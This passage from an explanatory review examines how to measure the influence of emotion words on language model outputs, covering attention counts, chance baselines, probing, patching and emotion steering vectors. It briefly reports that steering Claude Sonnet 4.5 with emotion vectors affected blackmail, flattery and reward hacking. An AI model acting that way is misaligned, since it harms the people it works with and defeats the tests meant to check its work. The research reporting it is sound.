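A score for each prompt word's direct influence also misses any influence that passes through earlier parts of the model's reply. Suppose 30 percent of the influence on a reply's second sentence comes directly from "scared" in the prompt and 70 percent comes from the reply's first sentence. If 90 percent of the influence on the first sentence came from "scared", the word's total share of the influence on the second sentence is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.90, or 93 percent.

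Walker and Ewetz calculate such totals with an attribution graph, in which each generated token is linked to the earlier tokens that influenced it. In 80 comparisons across three datasets, adding the graph always improved a method's score on the removal test, by 11 percent on average for two datasets and 16 percent for the third. They replace negative influences with zero to keep the calculation stable, so the graph can't show that a word made part of the reply less likely.

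Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses attribution graphs at a more detailed level, connecting features, which are recurring patterns in a model's internal vectors that researchers label by the texts in which they appear. Earlier versions of these graphs took the attention weights as given. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a text about Aunt Sally with "Sally", the graph showed only that the information came from the earlier "Sally". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, consider this a poor explanation because it does not show why the model attended to that word.

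Their solution uses the fact that an attention score is a product of two vectors. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. Leaving out constant terms and the part of each vector that the features don't capture,

$$\text{score}\approx\sum_{m,n}a_m b_n\left(u_m^{\top}W_{QK}\,w_n\right)$$

Here $u_m$ and $w_n$ are the features at the query position and the attended position, with strengths $a_m$ and $b_n$. The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term is the amount by which one pair of features raised or lowered the score. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributed to each link in the graph, so they can see what the attention was used for.

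In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from what these heads could detect at "Sally", the model predicted typical names for an aunt instead of repeating "Sally".

Averaging attention over heads can be misleading, as another example shows. The model answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, heads carried information from "banana" to the position of the color word, but one group of heads responded when the color fit the fruit and another when it didn't. Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the input to these heads. Attention to "banana" then fell in the first group and rose in the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". An average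 over both groups could give "banana" the same weight for either answer.

So far the method has explained a small number of prompts, and its features don't capture everything in the vectors, so some steps remain hidden. It also explains a token's score before softmax, not its final weight, which depends on the other tokens' scores too. In other work on the same problem, *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for the features that cause a head to attend to a token, and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also measures how much of the score its features leave unexplained.

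Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on about 3 to 10 percent of the heads to stop the model from repeating "Sally". When they held the attention of all the other heads fixed, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. They suspect that when earlier heads stop attending to "Sally", later heads start to, unless their attention is held fixed. If so, switching off one head without changing the output doesn't prove that the head played no part in the original answer, because another head may have taken over.

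## What a count of emotion words among the most attended tokens shows

According to the fourth premise, emotion influences the output more when six of a text's ten most attended tokens are emotion words than when two are. This could be false even if every token's attention weight exactly matched its contribution to the output, because the count also depends on how many emotion words the text contains, how much attention the other tokens receive, and which words the researcher lists as emotion words.

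### Defining the count

Let $a_j$ be the attention weight on token $j$, averaged over the heads, layers and query positions that the researcher has chosen. Take the $k$ eligible tokens with the highest values and call this set $T_k$. If $E$ is the set of emotion tokens, the top-k count is

$$C_k=\left|T_k\cap E\right|$$

The count depends on seven choices: the query position, the layers, the heads, $k$, the word list, the treatment of words that the tokenizer splits, and which tokens are eligible. Two options for each would give 128 ways to count the same text. Someone who tries several and reports the highest count will often have an impressive number, so researchers should settle the choices before they count.

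A chat model usually predicts the first word of its reply from a formatting marker at the end of the prompt, so the attention weights at the last position show what that marker attends to. Averaging over the tokens of the reply covers more of what the model writes. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) instead averages the attention each input token receives across all output positions, then sums over the heads. This avoids picking one position, but such averages can favor early tokens.

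A final-layer count leaves out the middle layers, where *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) found emotion processing to be most pronounced.

Averaging over heads may distort the ranking of tokens less than the differences between heads suggest. *ProxyAttn* (2025) took the 1,024 tokens that one head of a Llama model attended to most, in texts of about 8,000 tokens, and measured how much of another head's attention fell on them. Outside the first layer, the overlap was very high, and the heads differed mainly in how concentrated their attention was. But 1,024 tokens are about an eighth of the text, far more than a top ten, and an attention sink shared by all heads would produce much of this overlap by itself.

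Word lists miss some emotional passages and flag some neutral words. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) describes a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched, the coffee cold, and a man's photo beside a small urn. Most readers would recognize grief. Checking the passage against a standard sentiment lexicon turns up no emotion words and one negative word, "cold", which refers to the coffee. The count of emotion words is therefore zero, however much attention weight falls on "urn".

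Many strong emotion words are rare, and tokenizers often split rare words, which makes them harder to count. If "heartbroken" becomes "heart" and "broken", neither piece may match the word list, or one may match for the wrong reason. A common approach, used in *BERTering RAMS* (2020), is to add up the attention that the pieces receive. This keeps the word whole but favors longer words. Counting the pieces separately makes the result depend on the layer. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that in Llama2-7B, the earlier pieces of a split word received more attention than ordinary preceding tokens did in layers 1 and 2, and less in layers 3 to 17. The paper attributes the drop to the model having formed a representation of the whole word.

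### What chance alone produces

Suppose a text has $N=200$ eligible tokens, $K=20$ of them emotional, and a researcher lists the top $k=10$. If attention had nothing to do with emotion and every set of ten tokens were equally likely, the count would follow the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement:

$$P(C_k=c)=\frac{\binom{K}{c}\binom{N-K}{k-c}}{\binom{N}{k}},\qquad \mathbb{E}[C_k]=k\,\frac{K}{N}$$

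If the ten tokens were picked at random from a 200-token text containing 20 emotion words, the expected number of emotion words among them would be 10 × 20/200 = 1. The list would contain no emotion words in 34 percent of such texts, one in 40 percent, two in 20 percent, and three or more in about 6.5 percent. Three emotion words in a single top ten would therefore be mildly surprising, but in a collection of a hundred such texts, about six or seven lists with three or more would be expected by chance.

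The table shows how the baseline moves when one assumption changes. Attention still has nothing to do with emotion in any row.

| Assumption | Expected count | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 20 emotional tokens among 200, ten places open to all | 1.0 | 6.5% |
| Seven places always go to the first token and punctuation | 0.31 | 0.1% |
| The researcher first excludes 40 punctuation and formatting tokens | 1.25 | 11% |
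| 40 emotional tokens among 200 instead of 20 | 2.0 | 32% |
| Tokens enter the list in blocks of five neighbors | 1.0 | 19% |

In the second row, only three places remain for the other 193 tokens, so the expected count falls to 3 × 20/193, or about 0.31. A count of 1 is then about three times what chance would give, but someone who ignores the sinks would regard it as average. Ignoring the sinks can also hide a difference between two texts if punctuation takes seven places in one and four in the other.

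Adding emotion words to a prompt raises the count even if the model attends in the same way. In the fourth row, a count of three or more goes from unusual to common only because the writer used more emotion words. The usual comparison between an emotional and a neutral prompt is therefore nearly worthless, since the emotional prompt will tend to get the higher count even from a model that attends at random.

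Length has a similar effect in chat models, because the template (the system instructions and chat formatting) stays the same while the message grows. Suppose the template has 100 tokens and no emotion words, and one in five message tokens is an emotion word. The expected count among the top ten tokens is 10 × 10/150, or 0.67, for a 50-token message and 10 × 80/500, or 1.6, for a 400-token message. If the researcher lists the top tenth of all tokens instead, the expected counts are 1 and 8.

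*Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023) added encouraging sentences to prompts and calculated what it calls the attention contributions of the words in those sentences. Positive words such as "confidence", "success" and "achievement" accounted for more than half the total on four of eight tasks and for nearly 70 percent on two. The paper concludes that positive words contribute more. But the sentences were written to be encouraging, so these shares are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the scored words were positive.

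Random choice would be an unfair baseline if models attended more to rare words in general, since emotion words are rarer than "the". But common tokens seem to get roughly the share of attention that their number predicts, at least on average, once the sink at the first position is excluded. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that a model's thousand most frequent token types filled about two thirds of the positions in ordinary web text but received only 18 to 42 percent of the attention, depending on the model. Almost all of that gap came from the sink. If a sink takes 40 percent of the attention, for example, a proportional share for the common tokens is two thirds of the remaining 60 percent, or 40 percent of the total.

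### Why tokens from one text are not independent

The formula also assumes that each token enters the list on its own. In real texts, emotion words tend to cluster ("I'm scared and angry and so tired"), and attention often falls on several neighboring tokens at once. The last row of the table shows an exaggerated case, in which the text is divided into 40 blocks of five tokens, four blocks contain only emotion words, and two whole blocks chosen at random make up the top ten. The expected count of emotion words is still 1, but the chance of three or more nearly triples.

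A researcher can allow for clusters by shifting the emotion labels along the text by a random number of positions, counting again, and repeating this many times. Each shift keeps the clusters but breaks the labels' connection to the words. If the real count exceeds almost all of the shifted counts, clustering alone is unlikely to explain it.

Shifting doesn't remove the effect of position. Many heads attend more to nearby tokens, so when a message ends with "I'm scared", "scared" may be on the list of most attended tokens because it comes last. Replacing it with "ready" and running the model again would test this. If "ready" takes the same place on the list, "scared" wasn't there because of its emotional meaning.

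Pooling tokens also makes a small study look large. Ten attended tokens from each of 20 messages give 200 tokens but only 20 independent messages, so a statistical test that treats the tokens as 200 independent observations will understate the uncertainty. Adding more layers, heads or steps of the reply doesn't add independent observations either, because they all process the same text.

### Which tokens to leave out

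Unless some tokens are excluded, the list may consist largely of tokens that researchers don't want to interpret. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) reports that early heads in BERT favor the marker at the start, middle heads the separator, and deep heads periods and commas. These tokens often receive more than half of a head's attention, so researchers commonly exclude them. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), which compares models' attention with the eye movements of people reading the same replies, excludes special tokens from its calculations.

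It is less clear whether the count should also exclude punctuation. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) recalculated the weights in BERT's final layer after removing the part that can't affect a head's output. The separator and punctuation then received less attention, while the marker at the start received about as much as before. This suggests that ordinary weights overstate the effect of punctuation, which is a reason to exclude it. But *LLM-Microscope* found that punctuation can carry context, so a count that excludes commas may miss information about the feelings described before them.

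Neither choice is neutral, so it makes sense to report the count both ways. The case for excluding the first token and the template is clearer, because including them can produce a count that has nothing to do with the message.

Keeman gave six Llama and Gemma models short passages and asked which emotion each expressed. One set of passages contained words such as "devastated", and the other contained passages like the one about the kitchen table. Every prompt began with two worked examples. At the position from which the models gave their answers, the most attended tokens were the beginning-of-text marker, punctuation, the words "joy" and "sadness" from the worked examples, and "emotions" from the instructions. Keeman reports the same pattern for both sets.

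A top-k count with a standard word list would include at least two emotion words here, "joy" and "sadness", even for a passage that contains none. Texts without emotion words are a useful control because any emotion words among the most attended tokens must then come from the rest of the prompt. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) offers an expanded set of such texts.

Keeman's claim that the pattern was identical may be too strong. Another figure in the paper shows that emotion words got a different share of attention in the two kinds of passage, mainly in the middle and later layers (12 to 18 in the Llama models with 8 billion parameters). But here too, some of the difference would appear even if the model had no preference for emotion words, because passages without them give this part of the measure nothing to count.

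### How much attention the listed tokens receive

The count treats the token in first place and the one in tenth place as equals. Suppose two heads read "I am scared and my sister is angry about the move." from the last position and have the following five highest weights:

| Place | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First token, 0.85 | First token, 0.85 |
| 2 | "scared", 0.08 | "move", 0.08 |
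| 3 | "angry", 0.05 | ".", 0.05 |
| 4 | "move", 0.004 | "scared", 0.004 |
| 5 | ".", 0.003 | "angry", 0.003 |

Both heads have 2 emotion words among their 5 most attended tokens. But the emotion words receive 0.13 of head A's attention and 0.007 of head B's, almost 19 times less.

The simplest remedy is to report the share along with the count. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) uses a quantity that would help. It sorts the weights from highest to lowest and adds up the first $n$:

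$$C(n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_{(i)}$$

Here $p_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th highest weight. Despite the notation, this is a share of attention, not a number of tokens. The study used a cutoff of 10,000 positions for texts of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens because these positions held most of the attention on average. A list of ten words from a text of that length could leave out much of the attention.

The length of the list can also vary. *Twilight* (2025), which aims to reduce the compute needed to process long texts, points out that a fixed $k$ omits many tokens that matter as much as those it includes when attention is flat, and includes tokens that hardly matter when attention is peaked. The paper instead keeps as many of the most attended tokens as it takes to reach a chosen share $p$ of the attention. The tokens left out can then change the head's output by no more than $1-p$ times the size of its value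 vectors, a guarantee that a top ten lacks. Before using this method to count emotion words, a researcher would have to remove the sink and rescale the other weights. Otherwise, with $p=0.8$, the list for either head in the example would contain only the first token.

### Counting words and weighing them

*An Iterative Associative Memory Model for Empathetic Response Generation* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2024) compares counting emotion words with weighting them, and the two give opposite impressions. The paper's model identifies related words across a conversation and a short description of the speaker's situation. To select words from the conversation, it first finds the words in the description most strongly associated with the conversation as a whole, then picks the conversation words associated with those. It scores each pair of words separately with a sigmoid function instead of softmax,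 so the weights don't have to sum to 1.

They collected 8,012 words that the model had selected from test conversations. They ranked the words by how often the model had attended to them and, separately, by the weight it had given them, then calculated the average emotional intensity of the top words in each ranking. The most frequently attended words were common and unemotional, such as "that" and "it". The words with the highest weights were more emotional or less common, such as "traffic" and "accident".

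Yang and colleagues suggest that common words lead the first ranking because the model often links a phrase to a single word, as when it links "cuts me off in traffic" to "That". A simpler reason is that common words also have a higher base rate. They occur in more conversations, so they have more chances of being selected.

The frequency ranking adds up how often each word was selected, while a top-k count measures how many emotion words appear on a list. Both discard the attention weight once a word has been selected, which in this case reverses the apparent preference. Using the weights still doesn't establish what influenced the replies. The model was also trained to name the emotion in each conversation, which could have led it to favor emotional words, and its attention works differently from that of a language model's final layers.

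Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 the selected words and told it to pay attention to them. Its accuracy at naming the emotion rose from 37.9 to 38.5 percent. This comes closer to a test of influence than either ranking, but the gain is small, and the baseline was a prompt with no added words. Random words from the same conversations would have been a better baseline.

### Attention per emotion-related token

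An enrichment ratio divides the average attention per emotion-related token by the average for the other tokens, so it uses the weights and adjusts for the number of emotion words. If ten emotion-related tokens in a message receive 0.02 of the attention in total and 40 others receive 0.04, the averages are 0.002 and 0.001, and the ratio is 2. Attention sinks outside the message don't directly affect the ratio, because they reduce all the message's weights by the same factor.

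In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West applied this measure to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. They took 200 opening messages from a collection of conversations, 20 for each of ten emotions, and had the model write one reply to each. They told the model to act as a medical assistant, respond in one or two sentences, and rate how emotional the situation was.

Emotion-related tokens received 1.89 times as much attention as other tokens in the message, averaged over replies, steps, layers and heads. But the message as a whole received little:

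| Attended tokens | Share of attention |
|---|---|
| System instructions and chat formatting | 44.7% |
| First token | 34.8% |
| The reply so far | 14.7% |
| The user's message | 5.8% |

If a fifth of the message's tokens were emotion-related, they would have received about 1.9 percent of all the attention, and the rest of the message about 3.9 percent. These shares can't be worked out from the ratio alone, which would still be 1.89 if the message received 58 percent. The instructions in these prompts also contain the word "emotional" three times, so a top-k count that uses a word list might find emotion words in the template before it found any in the message.

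Attention to emotion-related tokens peaked at 7.5 percent in layer 13, followed by layers 14, 15, 10 and 11. These are roughly the layers where probes best detected the emotion in the model's vectors. The usual practice of looking only at the last few layers would have missed this peak, so for emotion in this model, even the attention weights don't support that practice.

How much the figure of 1.89 means depends on which tokens count as emotion-related. To get a direction for each emotion, Bollepally and colleagues averaged the layer-11 vectors of 400 descriptions of situations for that emotion and subtracted the average over the descriptions for all ten emotions. A token in an angry message counted as emotion-related if its layer-11 vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.10 with the anger direction.

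A measure based on the model's vectors can mark tokens that a lexicon would miss, such as those in a message labeled "angry" about a goose that stole a toupee, which contains no word for anger. But the vectors also contain context, so a full stop after "I was furious" could pass the threshold, while "furious" at the start of a sentence might not. The ratio therefore compares positions with different internal vectors and may provide little information about emotion words.

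The definition could also bias the ratio in two ways. Later tokens have more of the message before them, so they may be more likely to pass the threshold. They are also closer to the reply, and nearby tokens often get more attention, so position could account for part of the 1.89. The model also computes its queries and keys from the same running vectors that determine which tokens are emotion-related, so almost any way of grouping tokens by their vectors in layer 11 might produce unequal attention in the neighboring layers. Repeating the calculation with the direction for a different emotion, or with a random direction, would show how much of the ratio is specific to the emotion in the message.

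The other tokens in a message include words like "the" and "a", so a ratio above 1 might also mean that content words in general get more attention. And because the ratio compares averages, a single token can raise it above 1. In the earlier example, the ratio would be the same if nine of the ten emotion-related tokens had weights of 0.001, like the rest of the message, and the tenth had 0.011.

Bollepally and colleagues treat attention as a sign of where the model allocates processing, not as a causal explanation, and say that only interventions could show whether these tokens shape the replies. They acknowledge that they tested one model with one prompt and only 20 replies per emotion. The paper gives no margin of error for the ratio, and its appendix still has a placeholder where a result should be, so it looks like an early version.

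Even a reliable ratio wouldn't show what the attention did, as another of their results illustrates. They compared the layer-11 vectors of the messages and the replies with the direction for the message's emotion. The average cosine similarity fell from 0.239 for the messages to 0.125 for the replies, with the largest drops for "furious" and "angry". For "grateful" it rose slightly. A good listener might answer an angry message calmly, so the drop doesn't mean that the anger had no influence. But neither a count nor a ratio shows whether a reply soothes anger, echoes it or ignores it.

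### Predicting emotion from the shape of attention

A text's emotional tone can also be related to attention without any link to particular words. Reichman and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize a passage's emotion using only features of how attention was distributed. One feature is the distance between a position and the center of what it attends to. If position 20 gives half its attention to position 10 and half to position 18, the center is at position 14 and the distance is 6.

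Attention was spread most widely for excitement, while for sadness and surprise it went to nearby tokens. It was also more concentrated for sadness and disgust than for excitement and anger. This also makes counts harder to compare, because the ten most attended tokens may hold most of the attention in a sad passage and much less in an excited one, so the same count would represent different amounts of attention.

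Passage length could explain part of the classifier's 86 percent accuracy. Neutral passages in the dataset that Reichman and colleagues built averaged 177 words, compared with 44 to 77 for the other categories, and attention can reach farther in a longer text. Length alone might identify many neutral passages. Length is a poor explanation for the difference between anger and surprise, whose passages averaged 48.5 and 48.4 words, though topic or writing style could contribute to it.

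The classifier's success can't show that emotion words attracted the attention, because the features contain no information about which words the model attended to.

### A ladder of claims

The table orders the conclusions people draw from these measures by how much evidence each one needs. The last column gives the simplest measure that supports each conclusion.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Measure |
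|---|---|---|
| Emotion words were present in the text | A word list | No attention data needed |
| Some of them were among the most attended tokens | Weights from stated layers, heads and query positions | Raw top-k count |
| More of them were on the list than chance would put there | A baseline that allows for their number, clusters, position and excluded tokens | Corrected count |
| They received more attention per token, by a stated factor | Average weights for emotion words and for comparable other words | Enrichment ratio |
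| Information from them entered the layer's output | Value vectors, and attention traced back to the input | None of the three |
| They changed the output | A change to the words or to the model's use of them, with the effect measured | None of the three |

A raw count shows only slightly more than a word list. If the researcher hasn't excluded the template, it may not show even that, since the emotion words could come from the instructions. A corrected count can show a preference for emotion words, but not how strong it is. The enrichment ratio also measures the strength, provided that the comparison words are similar in position and kind. The ratio of 1.89 that Bollepally and colleagues report doesn't quite meet this condition, because it compares emotion-related positions with everything else in the message.

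The claim that emotion words changed the output doesn't depend on the claims about attention above it in the table. Information can move out of a word's position before the last layers, as happened with "Italy" in Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's experiments. If the same happens with "scared", the word could determine the tone of a reply without being among the most attended tokens in the last layers. A count of zero is therefore no evidence that emotion words had no influence.

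## Where emotional content is represented and how to test its influence

To measure the influence of emotion words, a researcher needs to know which layers of the model use them, and in particular whether the final layers do.

### Probing and patching on an emotional text

Suppose a model reads thousands of short texts whose writers reported what they had felt. Researchers store the vector at the last position after some layer and train a probe that computes a score for each emotion:

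$$\hat y=W^{\top}x+b$$

Here $x$ is the stored vector, each column of $W$ holds the weights for one emotion, and $b$ holds constants. For a vector with two entries, the weights might be (2, −1) for sadness and (−1, 2) for fear. If $x$ is (0.6, 0.1) and the constants are zero, sadness scores 1.1 and fear −0.4, so the probe predicts sadness. Researchers train a separate probe for each layer to see where the emotion becomes readable, as Tenney and colleagues did for parts of speech and sentence structure.

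A probe can succeed even when the model makes poor use of the information. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, trained probes to sort Reddit-style comments into six emotions and "neutral". A probe on the final layer of the small model Qwen3-0.6B was right 71.7 percent of the time, compared with only 51.0 percent for the model when asked. A larger model had supplied the labels, so both figures measure agreement with that model and not with people.

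Patching, which Curth and colleagues used on family stories, can test whether such a vector affects the answer. For example, researchers can have a model name the writer's emotion in two texts: "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" (pride) and "A housemate came at me with a knife" (fear). They then run the knife text again, but replace a vector at the last position with the corresponding vector from the cobbler text. If the model now answers "pride", the copied vector was enough to change its answer.

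Copying the running vector after the last layer from one run of the model into another will transfer the answer no matter where the model worked it out. Copying only what the attention or the feed-forward network of one layer added gives more information about where that happened.

### Naming an emotion depends on the middle layers

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues used both methods on ten models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Their 6,800 texts came from people who described an event and chose, from 13 options, the emotion they had felt. The models picked the writer's label about 40 percent of the time or more, compared with about 50 percent for human readers. The researchers analyzed only the texts that a model had labeled correctly.

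The most detailed tests used Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. Probe accuracy rose until about layer 10 and then leveled off. Copying attention outputs transferred the emotion mainly around layers 9 to 11, and copying feed-forward outputs worked in slightly later layers. Most of these tests involved copying outputs from several neighboring layers at once, so the boundaries are approximate, but layer 10 also had the largest effect when layers were copied one at a time.

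Tak and colleagues also replaced the outputs of attention with zeros or with random vectors of the same length. Doing this around layer 10 greatly reduced accuracy, while doing it in later layers had little effect. The other models showed a similar pattern. The researchers suspect that attention in a few middle layers gathers the emotional information at the last position, where the feed-forward networks then process it.

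The attention weights partly agreed with the results of these interventions. For each layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the researchers recorded the three tokens that each head attended to most from the last position. Early layers mostly attended to syntax. Layer 9 was the first to attend to emotionally important words, and it was also where attention began to matter for the answer. This match is some of the best support for using attention weights to study emotion, provided that researchers look at the middle layers.

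Emotionally important words stayed among the most attended tokens after layer 11, even though attention in those layers hardly affected the answer. The weights alone therefore didn't show where attention to these words mattered. In the last few layers, the last position attended mostly to itself, so a count of the most attended tokens there would have found few emotion words.

A control task shows that these methods can detect late attention when it affects the output. Tak and colleagues asked for the first word of each text instead of its emotion, so the right answer for "My dog died last week" was "My". Attention in the final layers mattered most for this task. This fits He and colleagues' finding that models use late attention to copy names.

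Another intervention used appraisal theory, which holds that emotions depend on how people evaluate a situation, for example whether they think someone else caused it. The researchers found directions in the model's vectors that tracked such evaluations and added them to the running vector at layer 9. Strengthening the direction for "someone else caused this" made the model answer "anger" more often, and weakening it led to more answers of "guilt". The same kind of change had no effect in later layers.

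In these experiments, the researchers removed attention from at most a few layers at a time, so other layers may have compensated. The models also only had to name an emotion in one word. A model replying to a frightened person may use emotional content differently and in different layers.

### Why studies disagree about depth

Zhang and Zhong conclude that the emotional signal peaks in the middle of the network, but their figures look more like a plateau. In LLaMA 3.2-3B, probe accuracy was 73.6 percent a quarter of the way through the layers, 77.6 percent halfway, 77.0 percent at three quarters and 76.7 percent at the final layer. In Qwen3-4B, it was 63.6, 72.1, 79.8 and 78.7 percent at the same depths. LLaMA peaked halfway and Qwen at three quarters, and both lost only about a point by the final layer. When scores are this close, small random differences can decide which layer ranks first.

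Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *From Syntax to Emotion*, reached a different conclusion using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's vector as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Each feature has a short description, usually written by a language model given the texts where the feature is most active. The researchers grouped the descriptions into topics and used GPT-4o-mini to sort the topics into syntax, concepts and emotion. In two Gemma models and one Llama model, syntax features appeared first, then concepts and finally emotion.

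Shu and colleagues counted a feature as emotional only if its description mentioned emotional states or language, whereas a probe can use anything that predicts the label. They argue that probes succeed in the middle layers because those layers contain concepts that go with emotions. For example, a feature for deaths in the family would count as a concept rather than as emotional, but it would still help a probe predict sadness.

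The rule for deciding when a category appears could also make emotion seem to arrive late. A category counts as appearing at the first layer where its average activation exceeds 5 percent of its own maximum and stays above that level for five layers. If emotion features reach an activation of 100 near the end, an activation of 4 in a middle layer doesn't count, though it might be enough for a probe to detect emotion.

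The final phase may also begin earlier than its name suggests. One feature that the researchers used to improve Gemma-2-2B's answers has a description beginning with "Emotional expressions". It comes from layer 15 of 26, which is proportionally slightly earlier than layer 10 of 16. When the researchers switched features off, those in the final phase had the most specific effects on particular emotions. But the features describe the whole running vector, so these results can't show whether attention in those layers brought in the information.

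The prompt also matters. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, probed five models on several datasets, with and without an instruction to identify the emotion. The table shows some of their results for Llama 3.2 1B, with layers numbered 0 to 15. The event descriptions come from the collection Tak and colleagues used, but with six emotions instead of 13.

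| Texts and prompt | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event descriptions, no instruction | 64% | 71% | 68% | 64% | 69% |
| Event descriptions, asked for the emotion | 58% | 64% | 77% | 77% | 79% |
| Tweets, no instruction | 55% | 55% | 54% | 53% | 55% |
| Tweets, asked for the emotion | 58% | 59% | 69% | 79% | 80% |

With the instruction, accuracy on the event descriptions leveled off near layer 9, much as Tak and colleagues found. Without it, accuracy peaked earlier and then dipped. On tweets with the instruction, accuracy kept rising into later layers. The same model can therefore seem to represent emotion in early, middle or late layers, depending on the prompt and the text.

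Maheswaran and Desarkar explain that when a prompt asks for an emotion, the model needs that information for its next word, so later layers preserve or strengthen it. When the prompt doesn't ask for one, later layers can replace the information with whatever else the next word requires. This replacement resembles the loss of facts about chemical elements that Lei and Cooper observed. It also means that results from prompts asking for an emotion may not apply to ordinary conversations, where users rarely ask the model to name what they feel.

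The studies also disagree in ways that the prompt doesn't explain. When Maheswaran and Desarkar copied attention or feed-forward outputs from one text to another, the answer seldom changed, even when they copied five neighboring layers at once. Only copying the running vector worked well. Tak and colleagues had also used five-layer windows, so window size can't explain the difference. If the newer result is right, emotional information may build up over many layers instead of arriving in a few. Neither study gives a reason to single out attention in the last few layers.

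Another measure is how emotions are arranged relative to one another. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, computed a vector for each of 171 emotions in Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers. The arrangement settled around layers 22 to 26, but much of it already existed in the token embeddings, before the first layer. The main axis correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.48 in the embeddings and 0.72 in layer 31. Where the model represents emotion therefore depends on whether one means the stored meanings of words or the emotion in a particular text.

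### Emotion without emotion words

Most of these studies include texts that name emotions, so a probe could succeed by recognizing words such as "furious". *AIPsy-Affect* addresses this problem with 192 short texts that evoke an emotion without naming it, each paired with a neutral version. In one, a man finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund through six withdrawals. In the neutral version, the account has grown through six automatic deposits. The people, objects and length are nearly the same.

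A standard emotion lexicon matched 6.0 percent of the words in the emotional versions of these texts and 7.1 percent in the neutral ones. A count based on this lexicon would therefore tend to rate the neutral texts as more emotional, even if a model attended equally to every word.

Language models can nevertheless tell such texts apart. In an earlier study with 96 texts of this kind, Keeman trained probes on six models to distinguish the emotional versions from the neutral ones. In the early to middle layers, the probes gave every emotional text a higher score than every neutral one. Accuracy at identifying which of eight emotions a text evoked was 1 to 7 percent lower than for texts that contained emotion words, and the drop was smaller for larger models.

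These results rule out emotion words as the explanation, but the paired texts still differ in other words, such as "withdrawal" and "deposits". A probe might be detecting words for losses and gains rather than anger or grief. The collection also includes 48 vivid descriptions of unemotional subjects, such as a lathe cutting brass. A probe that also responds to these may be detecting vivid writing rather than emotion.

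*AIPsy-Affect* may exaggerate how much other research depends on emotion words. It says the event collection used by Tak and colleagues marks emotions with words, but the text about the housemate with a knife contains no emotion words. It makes the same claim about stories that Anthropic had Claude write. Hollowell generated new stories with Anthropic's prompt and checked 300 of them. None contained the name of the emotion it was meant to convey or an obvious variant, though synonyms could still have given the emotion away.

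*Do LLMs "Feel"?* shows that a model can express emotion in response to event descriptions that avoid words like "happy" and "sad". Wang, Zhang and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B respond to each of 480 descriptions with six different emotions and found a direction in its vectors for each emotion. They looked for the neurons and attention heads that moved the last position's vector in these directions. Switching off the top two to four neurons in each layer sharply weakened the emotion in the vector, and switching off more had little further effect. The results for attention heads were similar.

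When the researchers adjusted these components directly, the model expressed the intended emotion in 99.65 percent of test replies without being told to, as judged mostly by GPT-4o-mini. But they had found the components by using an instruction to elicit each emotion, so the experiment shows how a model can produce emotional language but doesn't show that the events themselves caused it.

The most extensive evidence that emotion representations influence behavior comes from Anthropic. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal vectors over the stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed patterns common in neutral conversations.

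The resulting emotion vectors responded to situations as well as words. When a user wrote that their dog had died that morning after fourteen years together, the "sad" vector was active just before the reply, even though the message contained no word for sadness. In another test, the researchers changed only the number in "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and the activations changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous. Counting emotion words would miss that number, though a list of attended tokens might include it.

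To test for influence, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the type of rating used in chess. They added an emotion vector at the tokens describing half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if two activities had been equally popular, a change of that size to one of them would make it win about 77 percent of their comparisons with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile".

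The researchers also report effects on blackmail, flattery and reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task. They stress that none of this implies that the model has feelings. For questions about prompts, the size of the added vectors is a more important limit. These vectors were half as long as the model's average running vector, and a user's message may change the model much less. The experiment shows that emotion vectors can change the model's choices, but researchers would still have to show that a particular message activates them strongly enough to do so.

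Hollowell examined the texts that activated each of his emotion vectors most strongly. When a text contained the name of the emotion, activation peaked on that word only 6.1 percent of the time. At least 52 percent of the vectors peaked on tokens that don't express a concept by themselves. Counting emotion words can therefore miss the positions where a text's emotional information is strongest.

### How much emotional framing changes results

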